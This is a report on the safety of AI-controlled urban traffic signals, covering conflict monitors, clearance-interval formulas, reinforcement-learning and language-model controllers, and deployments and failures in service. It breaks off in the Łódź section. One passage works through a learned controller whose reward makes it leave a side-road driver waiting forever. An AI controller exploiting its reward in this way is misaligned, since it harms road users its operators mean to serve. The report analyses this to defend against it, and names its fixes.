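# Safety of AI control of urban traffic signals: failures, cyberattacks and human override

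## How city traffic signals work and where AI enters

Traffic signals divide time at a junction among road users whose paths cross. For much of the twentieth century, a timer kept each light green for a period that an engineer had chosen in advance. Cities now use software for some of this work. Some programs recognise cars and pedestrians in camera images, some recommend new timings to engineers, and a few choose the next green light themselves. The harm a program can do if it fails or an attacker takes control of it depends mostly on which parts of the signal it can affect.

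### From the road surface to the lamp

In a simple example, a main road running north–south crosses a smaller road running east–west. A loop of wire lies under the asphalt just before each stop line. A car above the loop disturbs its magnetic field, and an amplifier converts the disturbance into a signal that shows only whether something is there. Pedestrians register their presence with push buttons.

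The wires end in a metal cabinet at the kerb. According to the US Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility standards, a typical American cabinet holds the controller, the conflict monitor and the detector equipment. The controller is a small, rugged computer that times the lights and switches the lamps. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, the US manual on the subject, calls this computer the "controller unit" and uses "controller assembly" for the whole electrical mechanism, usually including the cabinet.

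The conflict monitor, which suppliers also call a malfunction management unit or cabinet monitor unit, is a separate piece of hardware that monitors the lamps and overrides the controller if it detects a forbidden display. It puts the junction into flash mode, a safe state in which the signals flash and drivers give way as at a stop or yield sign. The monitor does not choose timings, and cities base most of their reassurances about AI signals on it.

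A communications line usually connects the cabinet to a traffic management centre, the control room where a city monitors and operates its signals. Staff there can load a new timing plan, investigate an alarm or take over a junction. The line also lets neighbouring signals work together so that a group of cars meets one green after another. Engineers call this coordinated operation, and they call a signal that works alone isolated, or "free". If the line fails, a controller can normally run a plan stored in its own memory. This is a fallback, a simpler mode that a system switches to when a part fails or people distrust it.

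### Phases, conflicting greens and the clearance interval

A phase is a set of movements through a junction that get green together. Our crossroads might have four: north–south traffic going straight on, north–south traffic turning left, and the same two for east–west traffic. British engineers call this a stage. American controllers use up to eight smaller, numbered phases and run them in two parallel sequences, or "rings". Both rings must cross a "barrier" at the same moment, which prevents north–south and east–west movements from getting green at the same time.

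Conflicting greens are green signals shown at the same time to movements whose paths cross. Engineers deliberately allow a few of these, such as when a turning driver must give way to oncoming cars, so someone must record which combinations are acceptable at each junction.

The clearance interval is the yellow and all-red time that lets traffic clear a junction before the next green. Engineers calculate it from the speed of approaching traffic and the width of the junction. In the simulated city network of *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026), this calculation gives yellow times of 3 to 6 seconds and all-red times of 1 to 6 seconds. A second or two matters because a car at 50 km/h crosses a 25-metre junction in under two seconds, while a cyclist at 15 km/h needs six.

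### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Under fixed-time control, the signals follow a stored plan, usually a different one for the morning peak, the night and the weekend. The plan runs whether or not anyone is waiting.

Actuated control responds to the local detectors. *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* describes a simple version. Each green lasts at least 7 seconds. After that, the controller checks for demand every tenth of a second and ends the green as soon as it finds none or the green reaches its maximum length. It then moves to the next phase in rotation, skipping any phase with nobody waiting. The study left out the short timer that controllers in the field commonly use to hold the green after the last car.

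Adaptive control continually recalculates signal timing from live data, often across many junctions. The two best-known systems are SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Sydney. SCOOT (Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) adjusts the split (each phase's share of the green), the cycle (the time for one full round of phases) and the offset (the lag between one junction's green and the next one's). SCATS adjusts the same quantities by a different method. Both are well established. In *Green means go*, David Watts, an engineer at Transport for Greater Manchester, told Searles that his region had over 750 junctions on SCOOT and over 250 on MOVA, a British system for single junctions, and that their logic had barely changed in three or four decades.

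The label "AI traffic lights" is used inconsistently, and it matters less for safety than what the software can command. The City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) describes real-time signal adjustment on two Californian corridors as adaptive. Pittsburgh's Surtrac system also adjusts timings in real time from sensor data, but Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, presents it as AI.

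### Cameras and lidar that count road users

The most common way in for AI is through the detectors. A neural network finds cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images, or in the point clouds of lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The gain over a wire loop is real. Pradhan, in *Why Traffic Signals Need Richer Detection Inputs*, notes that existing detectors report the presence or absence of cars in fixed places, sometimes of bicycles and very occasionally of pedestrians, so engineers have to fill the gaps with assumptions from traffic studies. (Pradhan co-founded Roundabout Technologies, a company that sells the alternative.)

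A detector only places a "call", a notice that somebody is waiting for a phase, and the controller serves the call within its own rules. Larman's *Enhancing Intersection Reliability and Safety* describes a commercial example, a unit in the cabinet that processes video locally, without an internet connection, and triggers phase calls from what it detects. An empty lane gets a green if the unit mistakes a shadow for a car, and a pedestrian is left waiting if the unit misses them. Neither mistake can produce conflicting greens, because the detector does not decide which phases may be green together.

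Detection has a limited role, with one exception. Pradhan's slides include a red clearance interval that lengthens when the camera detects a cyclist still crossing. A longer interval is safer for the people in the junction. But if a city relies on the extension and shortens the standard interval, safety at the junction depends on the camera.

Official announcements can overstate what a detector does. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* credits "AI data processing and adaptive traffic lights" with safer crossing at a junction in Manly, a Sydney suburb where crowds arrive in bursts by ferry and bus. SCATS's slides about the same junction show three thermal sensors watching the waiting areas, but leave AI logic that interprets the data and adapts the timing to "future trials".

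### Software that advises engineers

Google's Green Light project recommends changes to signal timing but does not control the signals. It models each junction using driving trends from Google Maps. According to *Mobilitate urbană cu AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, by May 2025 the project covered 114 junctions in Boston and operated in 18 cities on four continents. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) uses a language model to let engineers manage signal plans by chat. Engineers otherwise have to maintain several plans for each fixed-time junction and enter the parameters by hand.

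Software of this kind only recommends signal plans. A poor recommendation affects traffic only if an engineer accepts it, and it then passes through the same controller and conflict monitor as any other plan. The weak point is the engineer's review, which can become less careful after a long run of good recommendations.

### Learned controllers

A learned controller is a signal controller whose timing rule comes from training instead of being written by hand. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score after each one and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher scores.

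The state is the program's input. At our crossroads it could be the number of cars queued for each phase, say 9, 2, 4 and 0, plus which phase is green and how long it has been green. The action is the choice of the next phase, which may be the current one again. The reward is a score, often minus the number of cars waiting. With 15 cars waiting, the reward is −15, and if the queues shrink to 11 cars ten seconds later, it rises to −11.

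A popular family of methods trains a neural network to estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, max Q(s′, a′) is the best value available from the next state s′, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After many simulated hours, the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. Nobody writes a rule such as "serve the side road after 60 seconds", so the controller does this only if that action has the highest estimate at the time.

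The choice of reward therefore strongly affects how the controller behaves. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, write the reward as R = −Σ wᵢφᵢ, the negative of a weighted sum of penalties for factors such as delay, emissions or near-collisions. A factor with no term in the sum has no direct influence on the timing. Their benchmark covers only vehicles and leaves pedestrians to future work, so a controller's score on it doesn't measure how well it serves pedestrians.

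In recent designs, the learned program can only request a phase. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026), the program requests the next green every 4 seconds but cannot select a yellow. A separate phase controller enforces a minimum green of 20 seconds and a maximum of 50, inserts a 3-second yellow at each switch, and ignores any request that breaks the limits. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) use masking, which removes forbidden choices before the program picks. Until the minimum green has passed, the program can only choose the phase already showing.

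A learned controller of this kind can decide who goes next and for how long, within limits, but it can't shorten a yellow or create a new combination of greens. This is a good division of labour, though in these studies the limits are simulator code, which is sometimes simplified. For example, the 3-second yellow above has no all-red after it. On a street, the protection depends on how well the roadside controller enforces the limits.

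Simulation overstates the performance of these controllers in other ways. Al Rafi and colleagues trained them in one simulated environment and ran them in a second, altered one representing the real world, on ten road networks modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China. They then introduced one realistic defect at a time: noisy or failed detectors, a delay before a requested phase takes effect, phase changes that the signal program forbids, different driving behaviour, and a different objective. Each type of defect made performance worse. Delay reduced performance the most, and it is common in practice because real signals often count down before they change. Some of the American phase rules they imposed forbid about 43% of all possible switches between phases, and when the AI controller selected a forbidden switch, the signal stayed in its current phase. None of the 18 remedies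 they tested worked everywhere, although some remedies for delays and forbidden switches did work across the networks.

Some recent research brings AI signal control closer to field use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) trains a controller on the full eight-phase structure used in the field, where many earlier studies used simplified signals. It reports 11–32% less delay than well-tuned actuated control at one simulated junction. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) converts trained neural networks into short programs that an engineer could read, but warns that simulator results "do not guarantee safe real-world deployment".

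### Language models as controllers

Researchers have tried language models in the same role. A program turns queue lengths into text, and the model reasons about them and picks a phase from a list. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, traces the progression from assistants for engineers to models that control the signal directly. One model it covers detected and resolved traffic conflicts in simulated data correctly 83% of the time, which is impressive for a chatbot but far too unreliable for a safety device.

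*Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) identifies two problems with using language models to control signals, slow responses and unreliable decisions, and proposes placing the model above a conventional controller instead of replacing the controller. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, add a second language model to correct the first one's errors and hallucinations. Yu (2026), in *DGLight*, uses a conventional reinforcement-learning network to score a language model's candidate actions during training, and tests the result on traffic data from Jinan and Hangzhou.

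*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, that has been used at real junctions. The team trained it first on decisions approved by traffic experts and then in a simulator. According to the abstract, it "now manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers daily" at ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city. The appendix describes a more cautious arrangement because the team found "direct, fully online model control is infeasible" under safety and regulatory rules. For routine traffic, a forecasting program predicts the next day's flows from 30 days of data, the language model drafts a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority review and approve it. Live changes happen only for incidents, with an expert supervising.

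The paper's own results seem to support that caution. On local incidents, such as a crash in one lane, the model's choice matched what traffic managers had done 85% of the time. Zou and colleagues also concede that they could not study instability from hallucination at scale.

### What runs on real streets in 2026

AI is in ordinary use for detection and advice, but software that picks signal phases live is much rarer. The best-documented American example doesn't rely on reinforcement learning to pick them, at least as its makers and public agencies describe it. In San Anselmo, a small town north of San Francisco, Roundabout Technologies' controller has run the busiest junction since August 2025. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) says the controller tracks road users in three dimensions, simulates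 the traffic up to ten times a second and selects the best timing "from allowable signal plans". The restriction to allowable plans is the part that matters for safety. The company's Y Combinator page, *Roundabout Technologies*, makes the broader claim that it simulates "all possible signal states". Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* reports a $250,000 grant to extend the equipment to all 12 of the town's signals, and a second installation before the end of 2025.

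NoTraffic, an Israeli company, also sells live control to cities. i24NEWS's *Can AI put an end to traffic jams?* (2026) describes cameras and radar at the junction and software that adjusts the signals as traffic changes. According to Vision Systems Design's *NoTraffic Solution Eases Urban Congestion*, the company's cabinet device instructs the existing controller when to change the light. The old controller stays in place and normally follows the software's instructions.

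Reinforcement learning has controlled live signals in Greater Manchester. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* (2021), the developer Vivacity Labs describes one program, trained in simulation, that made decisions for five junctions on a main road. At another junction, the company ran its system from 7am to 7pm without constant human monitoring, relying on automatic alerts. Watts, on the city's side, described tuning a flexible algorithm "whilst retaining all safety critical features". Vivacity Labs' *Smart Signal Control*, a listing for British public buyers, now presents the AI as part of the sensors, which plug into signal controllers and urban traffic control systems.

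Two Australian projects will test more. The City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) announced a trial at one junction in Petrie, near Brisbane, later in 2026. iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI* adds that the trial will use four cameras and two lidar units, keep the existing road loops and run for 12 months at that junction. The council is also replacing the roadside controller with hardware that manages each movement separately, without fixed groups or a fixed sequence. It is shortening the all-red time "while maintaining safe margins", but the announcement gives no figures. Of all these projects, Petrie comes closest to the parts of the system that keep crossing traffic apart.

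Brisbane plans a six-month pilot of AI signal control at 37 busy junctions from early 2027. Citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, the Russian agency ПРАЙМ reports in *Австралия выделит средства на проект по управлению светофорами с помощью ИИ* (2026) that operators in the traffic centre will keep control of the system and set the priorities among cars, buses, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

Most of the remaining research has never been tested on real traffic signals. This includes the masking and language-model studies above, except for the Chinese deployment. It also includes studies that can look like deployments because they name a city, such as the US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026), which uses a computer model of Sheppard Avenue.

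### Unsafe display, bad but legal timing, loss of the signal

The harm from a signal takes one of three forms, and each calls for a different defence.

A signal display is unsafe if it can put people who obey it on a collision course. The most obvious example is conflicting greens, and others are a missing yellow and a clearance interval below the required minimum. Such a display can cause a fatal crash within seconds, too fast for anyone in a control room to notice and act.

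Bad but legal timing causes harm even though the signals never show a forbidden display. A side road may wait five minutes, a queue may grow back through the upstream junction and hold up an ambulance, or pedestrians tired of waiting may cross on red. This is the failure to expect from a learned controller with hard limits, since the limits rule out only the forbidden displays and the program decides everything else. Some cases are borderline, such as an all-red period that meets the minimum but leaves a slow cyclist in the middle of the junction.

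A junction loses its signal when it goes dark, usually because the power has failed, or when it drops into flash mode. Drivers then have to work out the right of way among themselves, which may be tolerable at a quiet crossroads at night but is much worse on a six-lane road at rush hour. The conflict monitor is designed to cause this loss of signal when it detects conflicting greens. An attacker or a fault that trips the monitor repeatedly can therefore take a junction out of service without showing drivers a dangerous combination of signals for long.

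## What the hardware fail-safe guarantees and what it leaves open

A conflict monitor measures the electricity going to the lamps, so it works the same way whether a clock or a neural network sets the timing. It gives strong protection against forbidden combinations of lights by limiting how long they can last, but it leaves nearly everything else about the timing unchecked.

### How a conflict monitor works

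The controller sends low-voltage commands to load switches, which turn the mains supply to each lamp on and off. The monitor connects to the terminals where the wires to the street begin. Eberle Design's *EDI SmartMonitor MMU2-16LE Series User manual* (2016) describes an American unit that samples the voltage on every red, yellow and green circuit at least 32 times per mains cycle. Because it measures downstream of the load switches, it can catch a bad command from the controller, a switch stuck on, or a wiring mistake inside the cabinet.

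Lamps that always show the same thing form a channel. For every pair of channels, the monitor records whether they may be green together. Sixteen channels make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure*, by Ning, Zhang and Remias, describes the card that stores these settings, which has two small holes for each pair of channels. A technician solders a wire across the two holes to let those channels be green together, and without a wire the combination stays forbidden. Newer cabinets store the settings on a removable memory chip in a plastic case shaped like a house key.

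"Hardware fail-safe" is a slightly loose name, since the monitor is a small computer with its own program. The protection comes from its separation from the controller, with its own processor, table and connection to the lamps.

AASHTO, ITE and NEMA's *Advanced Transportation Controller (ATC) Cabinet Standard v02.03* (2022), a working draft from the American associations of state highway officials, transport engineers and electrical manufacturers, sets out the tests in detail:

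| Fault | When the monitor must trip |
|---|---|
| Two forbidden channels green or yellow together | Within 0.5 s |
| Two colours lit on one channel | After 0.45 s |
| No colour lit on a channel | After 1.5 s |
| Lamps differ from what the controller reports | After 1.6 s |
| Yellow shorter than 2.7 s | When the yellow ends |
| Less than 2.7 s between a green and the next conflicting green | When the next green starts |
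| No message from the controller | After 0.6 s |

The monitor must ignore a conflict shorter than 0.2 seconds, so that electrical noise doesn't shut the junction down. It may or may not trip on a conflict lasting between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds. It therefore guarantees that conflicting greens last no longer than half a second, but not that they never appear.

The voltage thresholds are set cautiously. On a standard American supply, a green circuit counts as lit above 25 volts in the conflict test but needs 70 volts in the test for missing signals. A green circuit at 40 volts, perhaps because of a leaking switch, can therefore trigger a conflict but can't pass the test for missing signals.

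When a test fails, the monitor cuts the current to a relay, and the cabinet switches the lamps from the controller to a separate flasher. The relay needs current to keep the junction in normal operation, so the signals also flash if the monitor loses power. Ashworth (2011) pointed out on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list that the monitor has to keep the controller connected to the lamps, and that springs or gravity disconnect the controller if the monitor stops working.

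After a conflict, the junction flashes until somebody presses the reset button, normally a technician who has driven to the cabinet. On Eberle Design's unit, even a power cut doesn't clear the fault. Some lesser faults clear without a reset. If the controller stops sending messages, the junction flashes and then recovers when the messages resume, but a third such failure within 24 hours keeps it flashing.

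Switching to flash mode has its own risk, because a driver approaching a green may suddenly face a flashing red. Signals normally have to show yellow between green and red, but Florida's transport department lets a monitor start flash mode at any moment (FDOT, 2018).

### A table of permitted combinations

Take the crossroads from the previous section and give the main road separate left-turn arrows. Drivers on the side road have no arrows and turn left when they find a gap. With a pedestrian signal for crossing the main road, the junction has six channels and 15 pairs. Five pairs may be green together:

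| | Southbound ahead | Northbound left arrow | Southbound left arrow | Side road | Walk across main road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Northbound ahead** | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Southbound ahead** | | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Northbound left arrow** | | | Yes | No | No |
| **Southbound left arrow** | | | | No | No |
| **Side road** | | | | | Yes |

Suppose both main-road directions have green and a faulty load switch lights the side road's green as well. Of the three pairs of active channels, the table permits only northbound with southbound. Either of the other two pairs is enough to set the junction flashing within half a second. In that time a car pulling away from the side road moves well under a metre, while a car on the main road at 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h) travels 6.7 metres.

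The monitor also counts yellow as active, so it would trip in the same way if the side road turned green while northbound traffic still had yellow.

The last "Yes" is a deliberate compromise. Drivers turning out of the side road cross the path of pedestrians who have a Walk signal, and the engineer relies on the drivers to give way. The monitor enforces whatever the engineer wrote in the table.

### How long the yellow and all-red should last

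The monitor applies one minimum to the yellow, but the right length depends on the speed of traffic. The usual formula is

yellow = t + v / (2a)

where t is the driver's reaction time, v is the approach speed and a is a comfortable rate of braking. Teaching material from the University of Idaho derives it from a "choice point", the closest a driver can be to the stop line and still stop safely. A driver who reacts for t seconds and then brakes needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a). Anyone nearer than that has to keep going, so the yellow must last long enough to cover the distance at full speed. Dividing the distance by v gives the formula.

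A driver travelling at 13.4 m/s who takes 1 second to react and brakes at 3.05 m/s² needs 42.8 metres to stop. The yellow should last 1 + 13.4 / 6.1 = 3.2 seconds, so that a driver at that distance from the stop line can also reach it without braking before the light turns red.

The all-red period has its own formula:

all-red = (W + L) / v

W is the width of the junction and L is the length of the car. For a 20-metre crossing and a 6-metre car, this gives 26 / 13.4 = 1.9 seconds. The National Academies give 3.1 m/s² as typical braking and 6 metres as a typical vehicle length. According to ITE (2023), both equations entered its engineering handbook in 1965, and a correction for slopes followed in 1982.

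Our crossroads needs 5.1 seconds between one green and the next, but the monitor enforces a minimum of only 2.7. If a faulty program cut the yellow to 2.7 seconds and removed the all-red, the monitor would not trip. A driver just inside the choice point when the yellow appeared could not stop in time. When the side road turned green, that driver would still be nearly 7 metres short of the stop line, with the whole junction left to cross.

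The gap grows with speed. At 22.4 m/s (about 80 km/h), the formula gives a yellow of 4.7 seconds, 2 seconds above the monitor's minimum. Cities set higher values, such as the 4-second minimum that DDOT (2013) applies in Washington, DC, but the roadside controller has to enforce them. One simulated bus-priority controller used a 3-second yellow without an all-red, which would pass a real monitor at any speed.

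Errors of this size matter because, according to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), well-timed yellow lights reduce red-light running by 36–50% and total crashes by 8–14%.

### Whether AI timing can cause conflicting greens

The usual safety argument for AI signals has two parts. First, the software chooses only among phases that contain no conflicting movements, so a bad choice can give green to the wrong traffic but not to two streams that cross. Second, the monitor checks the lamps against its own table, and if another failure in the cabinet produces conflicting greens, it stops the display within half a second. Conflicting greens would persist only if the controller and the monitor failed together.

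This is a good argument, and it holds even if the AI is poorly trained or the program picks phases at random. It does require a correct table, intact wiring, a working monitor and no tampering in the cabinet.

A person fills in the conflict monitor's table of permitted pairs, and the conventions differ between cards. On Eberle Design's card, a soldered wire permits a pair. On the card in the North Carolina Department of Transportation's *2018 Conflict Monitor Programming*, removing a jumper does. Both cards forbid every pair when new, which is the safe starting point. A broken solder joint on Eberle's card would forbid a legitimate pair and send the junction into flash mode, where somebody would notice, but a broken jumper on the North Carolina card would silently permit a dangerous pair.

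A mistake is harder to catch when an engineer copies the same faulty drawing into both the controller and the monitor, because the two tables agree and neither device reports an error. Modern cabinets can compare the controller's channels with the monitor's card, but this check detects only differences between them.

AI control makes an old error of this kind more likely to matter. Under a fixed plan, a wrong "Yes" in the table may have no effect for years because the plan never shows that pair. Software that can combine movements freely may eventually show it. The risk is greatest in designs without fixed phases, like the one planned for Petrie in Australia. For such designs, someone needs to check every pair in the table, including pairs the old plan never used.

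The monitor measures voltage in the cabinet, so it can't detect that a lorry has knocked a signal head round to face the wrong road. If a technician has swapped two of its input wires, it applies its rules to the wrong lamps. MoDOT's *Conflict Monitor Harness Tester*, from Missouri's transport department, describes a device for finding swapped wires. The technician puts the signals in flash mode, plugs the monitor's cables into the tester and powers each lamp circuit in turn to see whether the matching light comes on.

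The relay protects against the monitor losing power, and AASHTO, ITE and NEMA also require the monitor to test its own memory and have a separate circuit that checks its processor. Frankenberger (2011), replying to Ashworth, pointed out that the relay gives no protection if the monitor is running normally but fails to detect a conflict. Self-tests reduce that risk but can't rule it out. Eberle Design recommends a full test at least once a year, so a fault that the self-tests miss could last for months.

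Technicians can also switch off several checks for individual channels, including the minimum yellow and the test for missing signals. Some old junctions need this because they have unusual signal heads. The monitor then keeps running without those checks, and the junction looks the same from the street.

The monitor is also not completely isolated from the controller. In both designs, the controller can send a message that suspends the test for unlit signals, which is useful when a city deliberately turns some signals off. The conflict test is better protected because it uses only the measured voltages and the monitor's own table.

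The table and the monitor sit in a roadside cabinet, and someone who opens it can change them, as Ning and colleagues did in a laboratory. The two-part argument covers faults, which affect the controller and the monitor separately, but an attacker can target both at once.

When these conditions are met, AI timing adds almost nothing to the risk of conflicting greens. A city that relies on this argument should be able to show when it last checked the table, the wiring and the monitor at each junction, because that record is better evidence of safety than anything about the AI model.

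### Dangers the monitor does not detect

The monitor checks which lights are on together and whether the gaps between greens meet a low minimum. It does not check whether a green is long enough, a red has lasted too long, or the next phase is sensible. Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) noted in *Green Lights Forever* that someone controlling the lights could hold every direction on red or show very short greens without tripping the monitor. A badly trained program could do the same by accident.

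The monitor does not treat a two-second green as a fault. With a green that short, the first driver has barely started to move when the yellow appears, and the driver behind, expecting to follow, may hit the car in front. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* bases the minimum green on driver expectations and the time needed to clear the queue. The controller enforces this minimum.

The monitor doesn't check how long a red lasts, and a learned controller can earn more reward by leaving somebody waiting forever. Suppose one car waits on the side road while a car arrives on the main road every 3 seconds. The reward is again minus the number of waiting cars, counted every 5 seconds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Never serving the side road gives a total discounted reward of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10. Serving it takes a 7-second green and two clearance intervals of 5.1 seconds. Main-road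 traffic builds up behind the red and takes time to clear, which brings the total to roughly −18, so a controller that has learned its task perfectly leaves the side-road car waiting.

This sum doesn't include the time a driver has already waited, so the result is the same after ten minutes as after ten seconds unless more cars arrive. The driver may eventually decide that the light is broken and cross on red. Designers can fix this by counting waiting time in the reward or by having the controller enforce a maximum red time.

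The monitor does not ensure that pedestrians have enough time to cross. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s needs about 17 seconds to cross a 20-metre road. Pedestrian signals have no yellow, so the monitor checks only the gap between the end of the Walk signal and the next conflicting green. Under the American standard that gap must be 2.7 seconds, in which the pedestrian covers about 3 metres. A program that shortened the crossing time to 5 seconds would leave people in the middle of the road in front of a green light without triggering the monitor. Cyclists face a milder version of the problem, since they cover only 8 metres during the 1.9-second all-red.

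**Queues on a railway crossing.** If a level crossing lies 40 metres before the stop line and each queued car takes up about 7 metres, the sixth car stops on the tracks. The red light holding it there is legal, and the monitor has no information about trains. Preemption protects the car by making the signals drop their normal timing and clear the queue when a train approaches. The *Transportation Electrical Equipment Specifications* (2025) from Caltrans, California's transport department, describe a separate railway preemption assembly for the cabinet. Timing software has to yield to that equipment at once. It should also avoid building such queues, since each one uses up some of the warning time.

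### The yellow trap

The yellow trap can cause a head-on or side-on crash while every signal shows a permitted display. In countries that drive on the right, it affects drivers who turn left across oncoming traffic on an ordinary round green.

A northbound driver enters our crossroads on green and waits in the middle to turn left, but no gap comes in the southbound traffic. The controller then turns the northbound signal yellow. It will keep the southbound signal green and add a southbound left arrow, because several cars are waiting to turn.

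The waiting driver sees the yellow and assumes that southbound drivers see one too, because the greens for both directions normally end together. The driver is already in the junction and the light is about to turn red, so the driver turns, expecting the oncoming cars to stop. But the southbound cars still have a green and arrive at full speed.

The table of permitted combinations can't prevent this. It has a "Yes" for northbound ahead with southbound ahead, so it allows a northbound yellow beside a southbound green. The northbound yellow lasts its full 3.2 seconds, and the southbound left arrow comes on only after northbound traffic has a red, as the table requires. The danger comes from the order of the displays and what the driver concludes from them, since each display is acceptable by itself.

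Fixed plans can avoid the trap because an engineer checks the sequence once, but a program that picks the next phase freely has no fixed sequence to check. If its options include "both directions ahead" and "all southbound traffic", switching from the first to the second creates the trap, and the program may do this whenever the southbound queue is long. Emergency priority can also create it by giving a green to an ambulance's whole approach while ending the opposing green.

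Several measures prevent the yellow trap. *Yellow Trap Modifications & Settings* (2011), from Delaware's transport department, treats the trap as impossible where left-turning drivers may go only on a green arrow. Where they may also turn on a round green, it calls for a setting that stops the controller from serving a left arrow while the conflicting through traffic has green. The controller then has to serve the side road between "both directions ahead" and "all southbound traffic". This rule belongs in the controller, where it applies to every request from the AI. Where the trap isn't prevented, American rules require a sign warning drivers that oncoming traffic may have a longer green. The sign is a weak defence because drivers naturally assume that oncoming traffic gets a yellow when they do.

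Another remedy gives left turns their own signal with a flashing yellow arrow, which means "turn if you find a gap". The controller ties this arrow to the oncoming green rather than the green beside it. In our example, the northbound arrow would keep flashing as long as southbound traffic had green, even after the northbound lanes had a red. *Part 4F steady stop and go operation of traffic control signals*, a copy of the federal signal rules, allows the steady yellow arrow that ends the flashing to appear when oncoming traffic gets its own yellow, so a driver who assumes that oncoming traffic also has a yellow is correct. The two yellows also need to be equally long, so the Baltimore Metropolitan Council recommends matching them.

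Eberle Design's monitor can also check for the yellow trap at signals with flashing arrows, because the left turn has its own channel to compare with the oncoming green. Where left-turning drivers share the round green, the monitor has no such channel, and the sequence rules in the controller are the only protection.

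## Faults and performance in service

A conflict monitor is designed to end a display of conflicting greens within half a second. It is hard to check whether monitors achieve this on the street, because cities publish little about signal faults and most of the evidence comes from local news. Much of that evidence concerns ordinary signals, but it matters for AI control because a learned controller depends on the same lamps, detectors, communications and power supply.

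### A report of green on every side

Jill Gallegos, who regularly uses the junction of Santa Fe Drive and Mississippi Avenue in Denver, told the local television station Denver7 that she saw its signals malfunction on 25 July 2026. She said the signals looked red on all sides and then turned green on all sides, and that she saw this on several days that week. Tens of thousands of drivers pass through the junction each day. When the station asked the city's transport department about the signals, staff found a possible voltage problem in the controller log, dated 27 July. The department said that it had heard of no trouble since and that the signal was working correctly, but residents in a neighbourhood Facebook group described later problems.

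If every approach had shown green at once for long enough for a passer-by to notice, the conflict monitor should have left the junction flashing until a technician reset it. Denver7's report mentions no flashing signals. Gallegos may have been mistaken, since signal heads face the traffic they control and a person at the roadside sees some of them at an angle. But the monitor may also have failed, or its table may have permitted a pair of greens that it should have forbidden. A voltage problem is a plausible cause because the controller and the monitor share a power supply, though the log entry is two days later than the date she gave for the sighting.

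The controller's log can't establish whether the signals showed conflicting greens. Better evidence would be the monitor's fault memory, a check of its table and a bench test of the monitor, but the department's reported statement mentions none of these. Conflicting greens in Denver are therefore suspected but unconfirmed, and there is no sign that AI was involved.

### Detectors that miss people or wear out

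If a technician sets a road loop's sensitivity low to avoid false calls, the loop may not register a motorcycle or a bicycle. Where the side road gets a green light only when a vehicle is detected, the rider has to wait until a car arrives. The problem is common enough that 21 American states have passed laws giving motorcyclists, and in some states cyclists, a legal defence if they stop and then cautiously cross on red when the signal hasn't detected them.

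Cameras can detect bicycles but have other weaknesses. Gurugram, a city near Delhi, runs adaptive signals using 141 cameras at 111 junctions. In Hindustan Times' *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode*, Manoj Saini, an official on the project, acknowledged that heavy dust can blur the cameras and that periodic breakdowns can stop them detecting traffic. He said they detect vehicles within 20–30 metres. At about 7 metres per queued car, that covers only the first three or four cars in each lane, so the cameras can barely distinguish a queue of five from a queue of fifty. This may partly explain why the system copes with steady afternoon traffic but struggles at rush hour, when police often switch it to manual. Traffic staff also blamed sudden lane changes, motorcycles squeezing through gaps and queues spilling back from other junctions.

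Detectors also fail gradually. In Cebu City, Philippines, traffic managers reported that most of the city's sensors were failing, and the SCATS system that relied on them no longer worked properly, according to a SunStar editorial. Sambad English describes a similar decline in Bhubaneswar, one of the first cities in India's Smart City programme, where the automated system has stopped working at several major junctions and police control the lights by hand. Failed detectors are easy to overlook because the lights keep changing, and an adaptive system without good data can run legal but poor timings for months.

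AI can misread traffic even when its cameras work. Shanghai's traffic police use an AI model that spots congestion and drafts signal timings. According to 杨 (2026), an early version mistook brief stops, such as cars giving way to pedestrians, for congestion. A controller acting on this mistake could have given extra green time to drivers who were only waiting for people to cross. The police compiled more than 6,000 typical examples of vehicles held up in junctions and retrained the model in five rounds. This raised the accuracy of these alerts from 84.4% to 96.7%, which still leaves about one alert in 30 wrong.

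### Lost servers and lost connections

The best-documented failure of an adaptive system across many junctions happened in Łódź, in central Poland. *Wdrażanie systemów ITS na przykładzie miasta Łodzi i Bydgoszczy* (Kamiński and Oskarbski, 2017) describes how the city connected 236 signals to SCATS through a traffic management centre. The software ran on a group of servers with a high-availability mechanism meant to keep the most important programs working.

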